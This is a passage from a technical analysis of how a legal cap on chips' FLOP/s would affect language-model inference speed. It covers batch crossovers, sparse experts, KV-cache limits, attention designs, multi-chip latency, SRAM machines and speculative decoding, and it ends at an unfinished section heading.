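Their timings for the 32-billion-weight model are more useful for judging a cap. With 32 streams and short contexts, the system took 0.98 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights alone takes about 16 milliseconds, so that figure must be the time for a whole step, about 31 milliseconds, divided by 32. With one stream and a much longer context, a step took 23 milliseconds. Thirty-two streams therefore produced about 23 times as much text as one, and each ran about a quarter slower. Larger caches explain part of the slowdown. The counters showed the arithmetic side 73 percent busy, but 32 streams at that speed need only about a tenth of the chip's peak FLOP/s. Doubling that to allow for half-empty instructions still leaves most of the 73 percent unexplained. The counter reports the busiest of several units in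 each processor, so it may be picking up work other than matrix multiplication.

Timing is a more direct test than counters, because a cap matters only if it makes steps longer. In timings by Schwethelm and colleagues, the change came at about 80 and 140 streams for their two small models. Both numbers are well below the figure from the specification sheet but well above 25 to 49.

Padding could still make a cap slow a single stream after a smaller cut than either set of numbers implies. With 64-row instructions, a cap that slowed the matrix units would start to slow a single stream after a cut of about 214 ÷ 64, or 3.3-fold, compared with 37-fold for groups of eight. In the clock experiments by Ma and colleagues, some single streams slowed after a fivefold cut but hardly at all after a 2.5-fold one. These results are compatible with a threshold of about 3.3-fold, though the experiments do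 not isolate arithmetic as the cause.

A cap could give operators good reason to remove this waste. Siavashi and colleagues point to an earlier system, FlashDecoding++, that pads to eight rows instead of 64. An H100 can also do matrix arithmetic on its ordinary vector units, which need no such padding. Lockwood lists these units at 134 TFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, and a single 16-bit stream needs only 3.35 TFLOP/s.

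Siavashi and colleagues also say that providers rarely decode 25 or more streams together, because users would have to wait too long for each token. They give no data from working services, and Erdil's analysis suggests that providers with enough requests should want far larger batches. If Siavashi and colleagues are right, many chips already leave most of their arithmetic capacity unused, and a cap that cut FLOP/s severalfold might barely reduce even batched throughput.

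## How sparse experts and long contexts move the crossover

The formula b* = pC/(2B) assumes a dense model and short texts. Most large models now use only some of their weights for each token, and an agent's context can grow to many thousands of tokens. Sparse weights and long contexts both usually raise the batch size at which arithmetic becomes the limit, and with many models no batch is large enough to reach that point once contexts pass a certain length. Neither change makes a single stream less vulnerable to a cap, and one form of attention makes it considerably more vulnerable.

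### Routing tokens to experts

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each feedforward layer, the part of the model that holds most of the weights, with a pool of smaller networks called experts (Oncescu, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Opportunistic Expert Activation*). A router scores every expert for each token. The layer sends the token to the few highest-scoring experts and adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Qwen3, a family of open models, has 128 experts in each layer and uses eight per token.

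Different tokens go to different experts, so a large batch needs nearly all of them, and the chip has to read nearly all the weights. The arithmetic for each token still involves only its active parameters. The time for a step with a large batch is therefore

T = max(pN_total/B, 2N_active b/C),

and the two times are equal when

b* = pC/(2B) × N_total/N_active.

For a sparse model, the crossover is the dense value multiplied by the ratio of total to active parameters. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion per token, a ratio of about 18. On H100s at 8 bits, a dense model crosses over at about 295 streams and DeepSeek-V3 at about 5,360.

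The model is too big for one H100, so suppose 16 of them share it. The group reads the 671 gigabytes of weights in 12.5 milliseconds and does one token's arithmetic in 2.3 microseconds, so the group as a whole can do the arithmetic for about 5,360 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once. *LatentMoE* (2026) considers Qwen3-235B on 64 Blackwell GPUs, each holding two experts per layer, with a ridge point of 1,250 FLOP per byte. With 4-bit weights, an expert must receive about 313 tokens per pass to reach the arithmetic limit. Each expert gets only one token in 16, so the group needs about 5,000 streams, or 78 per GPU.

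Reiner Pope, lead author of *Efficiently Scaling Transformer Inference*, gives the same rule in a 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served*. He puts the crossover at about 300 times the model's sparsity and says operators generally use batches two or three times that size because real systems fall short of the ideal. He takes DeepSeek's sparsity to be 8, which gives batches of two to three thousand or more. But his parameter counts, 700 billion in total and 37 billion active, give a sparsity of about 19 and a crossover of 5,700. Both figures are far above the 25 streams that Siavashi and colleagues say providers rarely reach, although Pope gives no data from working services either.

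The attention weights and the experts of a sparse model have different crossovers, because every token uses the attention weights and only a few tokens use each expert. *The economics of speculative decoding* (Finn, 2026) calculates that, for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a B200, the attention weights reach the arithmetic limit at about 281 streams and the experts at about 10,950. At batch sizes between those, a cap would lengthen the attention part of each layer but not the expert part, unless the software can overlap one part's arithmetic with the other's memory reads. A cap on a sparse model therefore probably starts to reduce throughput earlier, and more gradually, than a single crossover for the whole model would suggest.

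### Small batches read fewer experts

With a small batch, the chip can skip the experts that no token needs. Erdil calculates how many it reads on average. Let s be the number of experts divided by the number each token uses. A given token misses a given expert with probability 1 − 1/s, and all b tokens miss it with probability (1 − 1/s)^b, so the expected share of experts read is

1 − (1 − 1/s)^b.

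For Qwen3, s is 16. One stream uses eight experts per layer, and 16 streams use about 82 of the 128. The next table applies the formula to Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active for each token. Those figures imply that about 8 billion weights are used for every token and 227 billion belong to experts. Speeds and totals are relative to a single stream, and the last row is the crossover for 8-bit weights on H100s.

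| Streams | Experts read per layer | Weights read, billions | Speed of each stream | Total throughput |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 22 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 15.5 | 35 | 0.62 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 29 | 59 | 0.37 | 1.5 |
| 16 | 82 | 154 | 0.14 | 2.3 |
| 64 | 126 | 231 | 0.10 | 6.1 |
| 256 | 128 | 235 | 0.09 | 24 |
| 3,155 | 128 | 235 | 0.09 | 295 |

In a sparse model, unlike a dense one, each of the first few dozen extra streams brings in new experts, and reading their weights slows every other stream. Going from one stream to 16 makes each stream seven times slower, so total throughput little more than doubles. Beyond about 64 streams, nearly every expert is in use, and adding more streams barely slows the others until the crossover.

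The formula assumes that tokens choose experts independently and uniformly. Erdil notes that this fails for models such as DeepSeek-V3 that also have shared experts, which every token uses. Real routing can also depart from the assumption in other ways. *XShare* (2026) reports that batches activated 62 percent of all experts at 32 streams and 95 percent at 64. Given 62 percent at 32 streams, the formula would predict only 86 percent at 64.

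Oncescu and colleagues timed the expert layers of a smaller model, Qwen3-30B, on an H100 and found that the time rose with the number of experts a batch activated. They then changed the routing so that each token kept its few highest-scoring experts and otherwise chose only from experts that other tokens already needed. With 16 streams, this cut the time in the expert layers by 39 percent in the 30-billion-parameter model and 15 percent in the 235-billion-parameter one, without a statistically significant loss of accuracy. Each token could still use as many experts as before, so most of the saving probably came from reading fewer weights.

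The table may still overstate the slowdown. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) measured passes that check several guessed tokens for one stream, which requires extra experts. These passes took less additional time than expected from the extra bytes they read, especially in Qwen3-235B, whose experts are small.

### What sparse experts change under a cap

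A lone stream gains nothing from the higher crossover. It reads only its own active parameters and does two FLOP for each, so its arithmetic intensity is the same as in a dense model. By the ideal formula, a cap on an H100 still starts to slow it after a 295-fold cut, even though a full batch of DeepSeek-V3 streams has a crossover of 5,360. **For a sparse model, the cut that slows a single stream is the dense value of b\*, without the multiplier.**

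A cap can also encourage an operator to run faster streams. Suppose a law cuts the permitted FLOP/s of the Qwen3-235B system 200-fold. The remaining FLOP/s are enough for about four streams. Together these read only a quarter of the weights, so each runs about four times as fast as in a full batch. Choosing such a small batch would have reduced the system's throughput by 99.5 percent without the cap, but doesn't reduce it under the cap.

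### The context length beyond which no batch is large enough

The chip reads an expert's weights once for all the tokens that use it, but it has to read every stream's KV cache separately, apart from any text that several streams have in common. Let W be the number of bytes of weights the chip reads, K the bytes of cache per stream, and N the active parameters. The step time becomes

T = max((W + bK)/B, 2Nb/C).

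Each additional stream now adds K/B seconds of reading and 2N/C seconds of arithmetic. As the batch grows, arithmetic can catch up with reading only if it grows faster, which requires

K < 2NB/C.

When this holds, the crossover is

b* = W/(2NB/C − K).

When the cache is tiny, this reduces to the earlier formula. As K approaches 2NB/C, b* grows without limit. When K is larger still, each stream adds more reading time than arithmetic time, so the chip stays memory-limited however many streams it runs.

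For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits, one token takes 140 billion FLOP, and the H100's ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth is 295. A crossover therefore exists only if each sequence's cache is smaller than 140 billion ÷ 295 bytes, or about 474 megabytes. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) gives the model's cache as 327,680 bytes per token, so the limit is about 1,450 tokens, or roughly two or three pages of text. The crossover batch size b* rises from 295 with an empty cache to about 450 at 500 tokens and about 950 at 1,000 tokens.

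Singh gets the same length, 1,400 tokens, but by calculating when the caches of 295 streams add up to as many bytes as the weights. His formula for arithmetic also counts the FLOP in the attention step, which grow with context, but for this model they raise the threshold by only about 3 percent.

The threshold depends on how much arithmetic a model does per token relative to the size of its cache. Llama 3 8B has a cache 40 percent as large as Llama 3 70B's but does only about a ninth of the arithmetic, so its threshold is around 410 tokens. Sparse experts also lower the threshold by reducing the arithmetic per token. If Llama 3 70B used only a tenth of its weights for each token and kept the same cache, its threshold would be about 145 tokens.

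At long contexts, memory may already limit throughput so much that a mild cap on FLOP/s would not reduce it further. Suppose eight H100s run Llama 3 70B with 8,000 tokens in each stream. After loading the weights, they have room for the caches of about 190 streams. Each step takes 23.8 milliseconds to read the weights and caches, but only 3.9 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, including attention. The system produces about 8,000 tokens per second, and a law could cut its FLOP/s about sixfold without reducing that rate. At 128,000 tokens per stream, by Singh's formula, decoding cannot exceed 11.3 FLOP per byte at any batch size, so a law could cut FLOP/s 26-fold without reducing throughput.

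### Measurements with large batches

In *SLIM*, Recasens, Agullo and colleagues (2026) investigated why throughput often stops rising as batches grow, well before the chip runs out of memory. They ran two small dense models, Mistral-7B and Granite-8B, on an H100 variant with unusually low memory bandwidth (1.62 terabytes per second) and read the hardware counters during attention.

In Mistral-7B, four query heads share each cached key and value, so attention's theoretical arithmetic intensity is about 4 FLOP per byte. With 256 tokens of input and 256 of output, the measured intensity was 3.95 for four streams, 3.87 for 34 and 3.96 for 258. Average use of memory bandwidth rose from 28 to 92 percent as the number of streams grew, but attention never exceeded 6 TFLOP/s on a chip rated at 989. With four streams, lengthening the input to 16,384 tokens raised bandwidth use to 87 percent and left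 the intensity nearly unchanged at 3.97.

This agrees well with the formula. On that chip the ratio of FLOP/s to bandwidth is about 610, which puts Mistral-7B's threshold at roughly 180 tokens, far below the 512 that each stream had reached by the end. Averaged over the decoding phase, the matrix units were active less than 30 percent of the time. A threefold cut in FLOP/s could still reduce throughput, because the units are busier than average when the chip multiplies by the weights. The models were small and dense, so the experiment does not test the crossovers of several thousand streams predicted for large sparse models.

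### How attention design changes the threshold

The threshold can be much higher in models with small caches. Pope tries to infer the threshold for Google's Gemini 3.1 from its price, which rises by 50 percent for contexts above 200,000 tokens. If Google set that boundary where reading caches starts to take longer than arithmetic, and the model has 100 billion active parameters, its cache would be about 1,700 bytes per token, around 1/200 the size of Llama 3 70B's. Pope considers this plausible but perhaps a little small. Google may have had other reasons for choosing 200,000, and the number of active parameters is a guess.

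Most ways of shrinking the cache also increase the arithmetic per byte read. Attention runs as many parallel units called query heads, and in the original design, multi-head attention, each has its own cached keys and values. At 16 bits, each cached number takes two bytes, and the chip uses it for one multiplication and one addition, which is 1 FLOP per byte.

In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one set of keys and values. The arithmetic stays the same, but the cache shrinks by a factor of g, the number of query heads in each group. The intensity therefore rises to 2g/p, where p is now the number of bytes per cached number. Llama 3 70B has 64 query heads in groups of eight. Without the grouping, its cache would be eight times as large and its threshold only about 180 tokens. Multi-query attention shares one set among all the query heads, but Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025)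 note in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding* that this reduces the model's quality.

Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer. All the query heads use this vector as both key and value, so Zadouri and colleagues estimate the intensity at about twice the number of query heads. *GQLA* (2026) gives an exact formula. With DeepSeek-V3's dimensions, each layer stores 576 numbers per token, or 1,152 bytes at 16 bits per number. Each of the 128 query heads multiplies by all 576 numbers to compare tokens and by 512 of them to form its output. This takes 128 × 2 × (576 + 512) = 278,528 FLOP, or 242 FLOP per byte.

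| Attention design | FLOP per byte of cache, 16 bits | Cut in an H100's FLOP/s at which attention becomes arithmetic-limited |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-head | 1 | 295-fold |
| Grouped-query, groups of 8 | 8 | 37-fold |
| Multi-query, 64 query heads | 64 | 4.6-fold |
| Multi-head latent, DeepSeek-V3 | 242 | 1.2-fold |

Singh's conclusion that decoding is memory-bound "everywhere that matters" seems right for grouped-query models with more than a page or two of context. Even storing Llama 3 70B's cache at 2 bits would raise its attention to only 64 FLOP per byte. Latent attention is an exception because it uses almost all the arithmetic an H100 can supply. Erdil finds that models with this design often become arithmetic-limited at contexts as short as 10,000 tokens. His DeepSeek calculations assume speculative decoding, which raises the FLOP per byte further and probably explains why he puts these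 models above the ridge point rather than just below it.

Long contexts also move the crossover for a single stream. At short contexts, Llama 3 70B does 1 FLOP per byte for one stream. At 128,000 tokens, attention raises the average to 2.6, so a cap starts to slow the stream once it cuts FLOP per second by about 113-fold, instead of 295-fold.

For DeepSeek-V3 the change is far larger. At 100,000 tokens, a stream has about 6 gigabytes of cache, using Erdil's figure of roughly 60 kilobytes per token. Attention then takes about 1.5 trillion FLOP for each new token, 20 times as much as multiplying by the weights. Even if the chips perfectly overlap reading and arithmetic, a cap starts to slow this stream once it cuts FLOP per second by a factor of about 8.5. A tenfold cut would make each step 17 percent longer with perfect overlap, and about twice as long if the chips cannot overlap attention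 with reading the other weights. A cap that would barely slow many individual short-context streams could therefore halve the speed of a single agent working on a long task.

Newer designs may remove much of this exposure by attending to less text. Finn describes two kinds of attention layer that alternate in DeepSeek-V4-Flash. One compresses the context 128-fold, so 100,000 tokens take about as much reading and processing as 800. The other scores lightly compressed positions with a small form of attention that needs less compute, then attends fully to only the 512 or so that score highest. Both still run close to the ridge point, at around 190 to 240 FLOP per byte for ordinary decoding, but they do much less work per token, so a cap has far less attention computation to slow down.

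## What limits the speed of a single stream

Because a single stream leaves most of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle, its speed on one chip depends mainly on memory bandwidth. An operator can get more bandwidth by spreading the model over several chips, but the chips must then exchange results hundreds of times per token, and each exchange adds delay. Software adds further delay. A cap on FLOP/s changes none of these constraints, although it comes much closer to limiting a single stream on machines that keep the weights in SRAM.

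### Splitting a model over several chips

Operators usually speed up a stream with tensor parallelism, which cuts each weight matrix into pieces and gives every chip one piece. The chips read their pieces at the same time, so their bandwidths add up. The weights of Llama 3 70B take up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits each. One H100 would need 42 milliseconds to read them if they fit in its memory, while eight H100s need 5.2 milliseconds.

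Each chip then holds only part of the result of each multiplication. Before the next multiplication can start, the chips have to add up their partial results and share the totals, which is called an all-reduce. For one stream in a large model, the results are only about 20 kilobytes, so most of the delay comes from passing messages between chips and very little from their size.

Erdil counts four multiplications per layer that must run one after another, with an all-reduce after each. Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, so generating each token requires 320 all-reduces in sequence. If each took 10 microseconds, together they would take 3.2 milliseconds per token, limiting a stream to about 310 tokens per second even with unlimited bandwidth and arithmetic.

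Adding chips also makes each all-reduce slower. If R chips pass messages around a ring, they need R − 1 hops to add up the partial results and another R − 1 to distribute the totals. Erdil assumes 1 microsecond per hop, which is about the best that Nvidia's communication software can do. When many chips share a model, cutting the matrices along both dimensions helps, because each all-reduce involves only about √m of the m chips. With a hop time of t, an all-reduce then takes about 2t(√m − 1).

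### Erdil's minimum latency

Let L be the number of layers and r the number of all-reduces per layer. The time for one step on m chips is

T = 2Lrt(√m − 1) + max(pN/(mB), 2Nb/(mC)).

Up to the crossover batch size b*, reading takes at least as long as arithmetic, so the second term is pN/(mB). More chips shrink this term in proportion to 1/m, while the communication term grows with √m. At some number of chips, adding another costs more time than it saves. Setting the derivative to zero gives the fastest arrangement,

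m* = (pN/(LrtB))^(2/3),

and putting this back into the formula gives the minimum latency,

T_min = 3(Lrt)^(2/3) × (pN/B)^(1/3) − 2Lrt.

This holds when m* is above 1. Otherwise a single chip is fastest and the minimum is pN/B. The result depends on the size of the weights, the bandwidth, the number of layers and the hop time, but not on C, the peak FLOP/s. Erdil derives it for a batch of b* streams, but a single stream has the same minimum because the chips take just as long to read the weights.

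For Llama 3 70B at 16 bits on H100s, the formula gives 26 chips and about 4.2 milliseconds per token. Reading the weights takes 1.6 milliseconds of that and communication takes 2.6. The stream needs about 33 TFLOP/s of arithmetic, 0.13 percent of what the 26 chips could do.

Communication time also reduces the effect of a very deep cap. As on one chip, arithmetic doesn't take longer than reading until the cap has cut FLOP/s about 295-fold. Beyond that point, a deeper cap lengthens the arithmetic but not the communication. A thousandfold cut would lengthen the arithmetic to 5.4 milliseconds and the whole step to 8.1, so the stream would slow from about 236 tokens per second to 124. On one chip, which has no communication to wait for, the same cut would reduce the speed by 70 percent.

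Because the minimum contains the cube root of the reading time, extra bandwidth increases speed less than proportionally. Doubling the H100's bandwidth would raise Llama 3 70B from 236 to about 310 tokens per second. Halving either the hop time or the number of all-reduces per layer would raise it to about 364. Some models come close to halving the all-reduces by running attention and the feedforward layer in parallel. Erdil concludes that communication delay limits the speed of inference at scale more than memory bandwidth does.

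His 2025 table applies the formula to five models on H100s:

| Model | Number of H100s | Maximum tokens per second for one stream |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11 | 966 |
| Llama 3 70B | 26 | 234 |
| GPT-3 | 42 | 148 |
| PaLM-540B | 79 | 86 |
| GPT-4-like model | 173 | 56 |

These are theoretical maxima for short contexts on a chip that is now two generations old. With the B200's 8 terabytes per second and 8-bit weights, the same formula gives about 444 tokens per second for Llama 3 70B on nine chips. The time one chip needs to read the weights falls almost fivefold, but the speed less than doubles.

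The GPT-4 figure matches what the formula gives if the chips read all of the model's reported 1.8 trillion weights on every pass, as a large batch would require. For a single stream, they need to read only the experts it uses. If GPT-4 has 280 billion active parameters, as 560 billion FLOP per token would imply, a single stream could reach about 109 tokens per second on 50 chips.

Some evidence suggests that the formula describes real systems reasonably well. If the number of layers grows with the fourth root of a model's size, as it roughly does in one well-known family of dense models, the minimum latency grows with the square root of the size. Erdil compares this with the best times that Pope and colleagues measured for three PaLM models on Google's TPU v4 chips: 4 milliseconds per token at 8 billion weights, 13 at 62 billion and 32 at 540 billion. The square-root rule predicts an 8.2-fold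 rise from the smallest model to the largest, and the measured rise was eightfold.

The absolute speeds are probably too optimistic for ordinary software. Nvidia's communication library adds a fixed delay of about 7 microseconds to each all-reduce, and more when the chips sit in different servers. With Erdil's more detailed estimate of these delays, the 26 H100s would generate about 139 tokens per second instead of 236. The fastest providers using Nvidia chips reached about 150 tokens per second for this model in 2024, but they may have used 8-bit weights or other shortcuts that the calculation leaves out.

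The formula also assumes that chips do nothing while they wait for an all-reduce. They could use the time to load the next weights into the small cache on the processor. Erdil calculates that 35 H100s have enough combined cache for a whole layer of a 70-billion-weight model. If loading overlapped completely with communication, those chips could reach about 320 tokens per second, and communication alone would limit their speed.

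In *Efficient LLM Inference*, Davies, Crago and colleagues at Nvidia's research division (2025) calculate much higher speeds with a similar model because they assume much faster communication. To get the time per step, they take the longer of the arithmetic and reading times and add the synchronisation time. They assume three all-reduces per layer, each taking 0.2 microseconds on small systems and 1.5 on large ones. For Llama 3 70B at a context of 4,000 tokens, they calculate 486 tokens per second on eight chips with 4 terabytes per second of memory bandwidth each, about 1,200 on 32 chips and 2,100 on 128. Going from eight chips to 128 provides sixteen times the bandwidth but makes the stream only a little over four times as fast, because synchronisation takes up about three quarters of each step on 128 chips.

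Davies and colleagues conclude that an all-reduce has to take about 1 microsecond or less, or the extra bandwidth is wasted. They think hardware designs can easily exceed 2,000 tokens per second for one user. More FLOP/s would not raise that to 10,000, which they think would need smaller models, shorter contexts or new algorithms.

### Launch overhead on a single chip

Even on one chip, a stream often runs far below the limit set by the chip's memory bandwidth. Chen tested this in May 2026 with three models of 7 to 8 billion weights, four Nvidia chips and four context lengths from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens. Four of the 48 combinations ran out of memory on the L4, a small, cheap chip. In each of the other 44, Chen timed 30 decoding steps at batch size 1 and compared the median with the time the chip would need to read the weights and the KV cache at its rated bandwidth.

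The chips with the fastest memory came furthest from their limits. For Qwen-2.5-7B with 2,048 tokens of context, the results were:

| Chip | Bandwidth, TB/s | Share of the bandwidth limit reached |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 3.35 | 27% |
| A100 | 2.04 | 31% |
| L40S | 0.86 | 72% |
| L4 | 0.30 | 81% |

The H100 has 11 times the L4's bandwidth but ran this model only about four times as fast.

Launch overhead is part of the reason. A pass through a model runs hundreds of small programs called kernels, each of which does one job, such as a matrix multiplication or a normalisation. The host computer's processor has to send each kernel to the chip, which Chen estimates takes about 30 microseconds. On an L4, a typical kernel runs for 200 microseconds, so the host can prepare the next one before it finishes. On an H100, the same kernel takes about 10 microseconds, and the chip sits idle until the next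 one arrives.

To test this explanation, Chen used CUDA Graphs, an Nvidia feature that records the whole sequence of kernels once and replays it with a single command. The kernels stay the same. Chen decided in advance that a speedup below 1.15 times on the H100, or above 1.15 times on the L4, would refute the explanation. Over ten sessions, the H100 ran an average of 1.26 times as fast, going from 14.8 to 11.8 milliseconds per token. The L4 ran only 1.03 times as fast.

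This is good evidence that launch overhead slows the H100, but the overhead accounts for less than a third of the gap between the measured step time and the 4.6 milliseconds that reading the weights and cache should take. Even with CUDA Graphs, the H100 reached only about 38 percent of its limit. Chen's breakdown attributes 11 milliseconds of each step to launches, but removing them saved only 3 milliseconds.

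Much of the rest may come from inefficient software. In a separate test with four streams, lengthening the context from 2,048 to 16,384 tokens raised the H100's step time from 14.8 to 55 milliseconds, although reading the extra cache should take about 1 millisecond. Chen used a standard PyTorch setup, not a specialised serving engine, so the 27 percent is a better measure of this kind of software than of what an H100 can do.

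The L4 results show more directly that step time depends more on bytes than on arithmetic. Chen compressed Qwen's weights to about 4 bits and ran them with software tuned for the L4. The step time fell from 62 to 17 milliseconds, almost in proportion to the bytes, while the number of multiplications per token stayed the same. Two other 4-bit programs cut it only to 59 and 45 milliseconds, apparently because they handled the compressed weights less efficiently.

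### GLM-5 on eight B200s

TileRT, a program built to run one stream as fast as possible, removes much of this overhead. It compiles the whole decoding process into a single program that stays on the chip, instead of sending the chip one kernel after another. According to *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), CUDA Graphs speeds up launches but still leaves separate kernels, and each switch between kernels takes time and clears the data held on the chip. In TileRT, some groups of threads fetch data while others calculate or communicate, and intermediate results can stay on the chip.

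In August 2026, Shan and colleagues reported tests of TileRT on eight B200s with GLM-5, a mixture-of-experts model from the Chinese company Z.ai. With 8-bit weights and 1,000 tokens each of input and output, TileRT reached 494 tokens per second. The best conventional engine in their data reached 136 at 8 bits and 256 at 4 bits. With 8,000 tokens of input, TileRT's speed fell to 340. It could serve only one request at a time, so the operator gave up a lot of total throughput for this speed.

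Eight B200s have a combined bandwidth of 64 terabytes per second. GLM-5 has 744 billion parameters, but Shan and colleagues put the weights it reads for one token at 42 gigabytes at 8 bits. This is consistent with the 40 billion active parameters that vLLM's *From Day 0 to Production SLAs* (2026) gives for GLM-5.2, a later version of the same size. The bandwidth limit is therefore

64,000 ÷ 42 ≈ 1,520 tokens per second,

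and 494 is about a third of it. Shan and colleagues quote a limit of 3,047 tokens per second, but that applies to 4-bit weights, which take up only 21 gigabytes per token. TileRT had no 4-bit mode when they tested it.

However, a third is probably too high, because the 494 tokens per second almost certainly include speculative decoding, which can produce several tokens per pass. Shan and colleagues don't say whether it was on in their test. In a July 2026 post for vLLM (2026), the maker of widely used serving software, TileRT's developers write that speculation runs from the first decoding step, and their launch command turns it on. They give speeds for an average of 3.2 tokens per pass. In the project's documentation, TileRT (2026), they also claim up to 500 tokens per second for GLM-5 at 8 bits, in a benchmark that used speculation.

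If the tested system also averaged 3.2 tokens per pass, it made about 154 passes per second, or one every 6.5 milliseconds. Reading 42 gigabytes takes only 0.66 milliseconds. Each pass must have read more than 42 gigabytes, because checking several tokens at once requires more experts, but the chips were probably still using well under half of their bandwidth. Shan and colleagues blame delays rather than bandwidth for the remaining gap. They note that memory bandwidth grows two- to threefold with each generation of chips, while the delay before requested data arrives has not improved.

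A cap on FLOP/s would have to be very low to slow this system. If each pass checks four tokens, a model with 40 billion active parameters needs about 320 billion FLOP per pass, excluding attention. Eight B200s can do that in roughly 8 microseconds at their 8-bit peak. A hundredfold cut in FLOP/s would raise this to 0.8 milliseconds, which would lengthen each pass by only about 12 percent even if none of the computation overlapped with other work. The slowdown could be larger if padding makes the matrix units do far more than 320 billion operations per pass.

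Other systems have reached similar or higher speeds. In July 2026, LMSYS's *Serving GLM5.2 NVFP4 Agentic Workload with SGLang* reported more than 500 tokens per second for a single GLM-5.2 stream on eight B300s, using a conventional engine with 4-bit weights and speculation. TileRT's advantage over conventional software may therefore be smaller than Shan and colleagues' comparison suggests. TileRT says it has exceeded 1,000 tokens per second on a version of Xiaomi's trillion-parameter MiMo-V2.5-Pro, using one server with eight chips. Xiaomi and TileRT reached that speed by designing the model and the software together, without new chips.

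### Machines that keep the weights in SRAM

Some companies build machines that keep the weights in SRAM instead of HBM. Cerebras makes a processor out of an entire silicon wafer. According to Shan and colleagues, its CS-3 has about 900,000 cores, 44 gigabytes of SRAM and 21 petabytes per second of bandwidth. That is more than 300 times the combined bandwidth of eight B200s. Groq, whose technology Nvidia now sells, uses smaller chips, and its compiler schedules in advance when each chip calculates and sends data. Each chip has so little memory that a large model has to be spread over a great many of them.

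These machines run single streams very fast. In May 2026, Cerebras served Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, at 981 tokens per second. VentureBeat's *Cerebras says its chips run a trillion parameter AI model* (2026) reports that the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured this speed and found it 6.7 times that of the next-fastest provider using GPUs. In August, Cerebras (2026) said its machines run OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at up to 750 tokens per second in a new "Ultrafast" mode. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026) puts this at five times the speed of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in its fast mode.

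Because SRAM raises bandwidth far more than it raises FLOP/s, it brings the crossover batch size down to a few streams. Davies and colleagues give specifications for several hypothetical designs, from which the crossover for 8-bit weights follows:

| Design | Bandwidth, TB/s | Peak, PFLOP/s | b*, streams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip with HBM | 4 | 2.25 | 281 |
| Chip with SRAM only | 117 | 1.13 | 4.8 |
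| Wafer with SRAM only | 2,250 | 28.13 | 6.3 |

On the SRAM designs, a five- or sixfold cut in FLOP/s is enough to make the arithmetic for one stream take as long as reading its weights. On the HBM chip, it takes a 281-fold cut. With 16-bit weights, a single stream would need 21 PFLOP/s to use all of a CS-3's bandwidth, compared with 3.35 TFLOP/s on an H100.

How much the stream then slows depends again on synchronisation, which takes up most of each step once reading is so fast. Suppose Llama 3 70B runs at 8 bits either on eight of the HBM chips or on seven of the wafers, with each wafer holding about a seventh of the layers. A single stream passes through the wafers in turn, so only one of them works on it at a time. Davies and colleagues assume that an all-reduce takes at least 0.8 microseconds on a wafer, or 192 microseconds per token for this model. Reading the weights adds 31 microseconds,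 and the arithmetic, at full rate, takes only 5. Leaving out attention, the speeds in tokens per second are:

| Cut in FLOP/s | Eight HBM chips | Seven SRAM wafers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 447 | 4,480 |
| 10-fold | 447 | 4,140 |
| 50-fold | 447 | 2,270 |
| 281-fold | 447 | 630 |
| 1,000-fold | 128 | 193 |

The full model of Davies and colleagues gives 486 for the eight HBM chips, so these figures are approximate. A tenfold cut takes the wafers past their crossover but slows their stream by only 8 percent. A 50-fold cut halves the wafers' speed but has no effect on the HBM chips. By the time the HBM chips begin to slow, the wafers have lost most of their advantage. A deep enough cap would therefore make SRAM machines much less attractive to a developer who wants fast agents, though it would not make them slower than HBM machines in this example.

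Real SRAM machines may be less sensitive to a cap than their crossover suggests. A CS-3 has enough bandwidth to read a trillion 8-bit weights in about 48 microseconds, if the model is spread over enough wafers and the stream passes through them in turn. Cerebras ran Kimi K2.6 at 981 tokens per second, or about 1,020 microseconds per token, and the model uses only some of its weights for each token. Reading the weights therefore took less than 5 percent of the time, unless they were stored at higher precision. If most of the rest was communication and other delays rather than arithmetic, a cap would have to cut FLOP per second by much more than a factor of six before a user noticed the difference.

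## When a FLOP cap does slow a single stream

In ordinary decoding, one stream uses about a third of a percent of an H100's arithmetic capacity, so only a very strict cap slows it. Developers have found several ways for a single agent to use the idle capacity and finish sooner. An agent that does this needs more FLOP/s to maintain its speed, so a less strict cap is enough to slow it. Reading new input takes a lot of arithmetic even without these methods.

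### Draft, verify and accept

A language model writes one token per pass, but it can check a run of candidate tokens in a single pass by computing what it would have written at each position. Speculative decoding gets the candidates from a drafter, a method of guessing the next tokens using little compute.

Suppose the drafter guesses three tokens. The full model then runs one pass over four tokens, the last confirmed token and the three guesses, and produces four predictions. It checks the guesses in order against these predictions and accepts them until one fails. It replaces the failed guess with its own token and discards the rest of the draft. If all three guesses pass, the fourth prediction supplies an extra token. Each pass therefore yields one to four tokens.

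In theory, the acceptance rule keeps the output probabilities the same as in ordinary decoding. *Speculative Decoding* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that real outputs still vary somewhat, but rounding makes the outputs of ordinary decoding vary too when the batch size changes.

The drafter may be a small separate model, a few extra layers attached to the full model, or a simple search for phrases that occurred earlier in the text. The search works well when an agent edits code and repeats much of it. *SPEED-Bench* (Abramovich, Ashkenazi and colleagues, 2026) lists DeepSeek-R1, Qwen3-Next, Nemotron-3 and MiMo-V2-Flash among the models whose developers built in the drafting layers from the start.

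If each guess has the same chance α of passing and the drafter makes γ guesses, the average number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^(γ+1)) / (1 − α).

With α at 0.81, three guesses give three tokens per pass. Seven guesses give only 4.3 tokens and fifteen give 5.1, because a guess counts only if all the earlier ones were right. *The economics of speculative decoding* notes that a constant α is optimistic, since the real acceptance rate is lower for later guesses.

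### The arithmetic per accepted token

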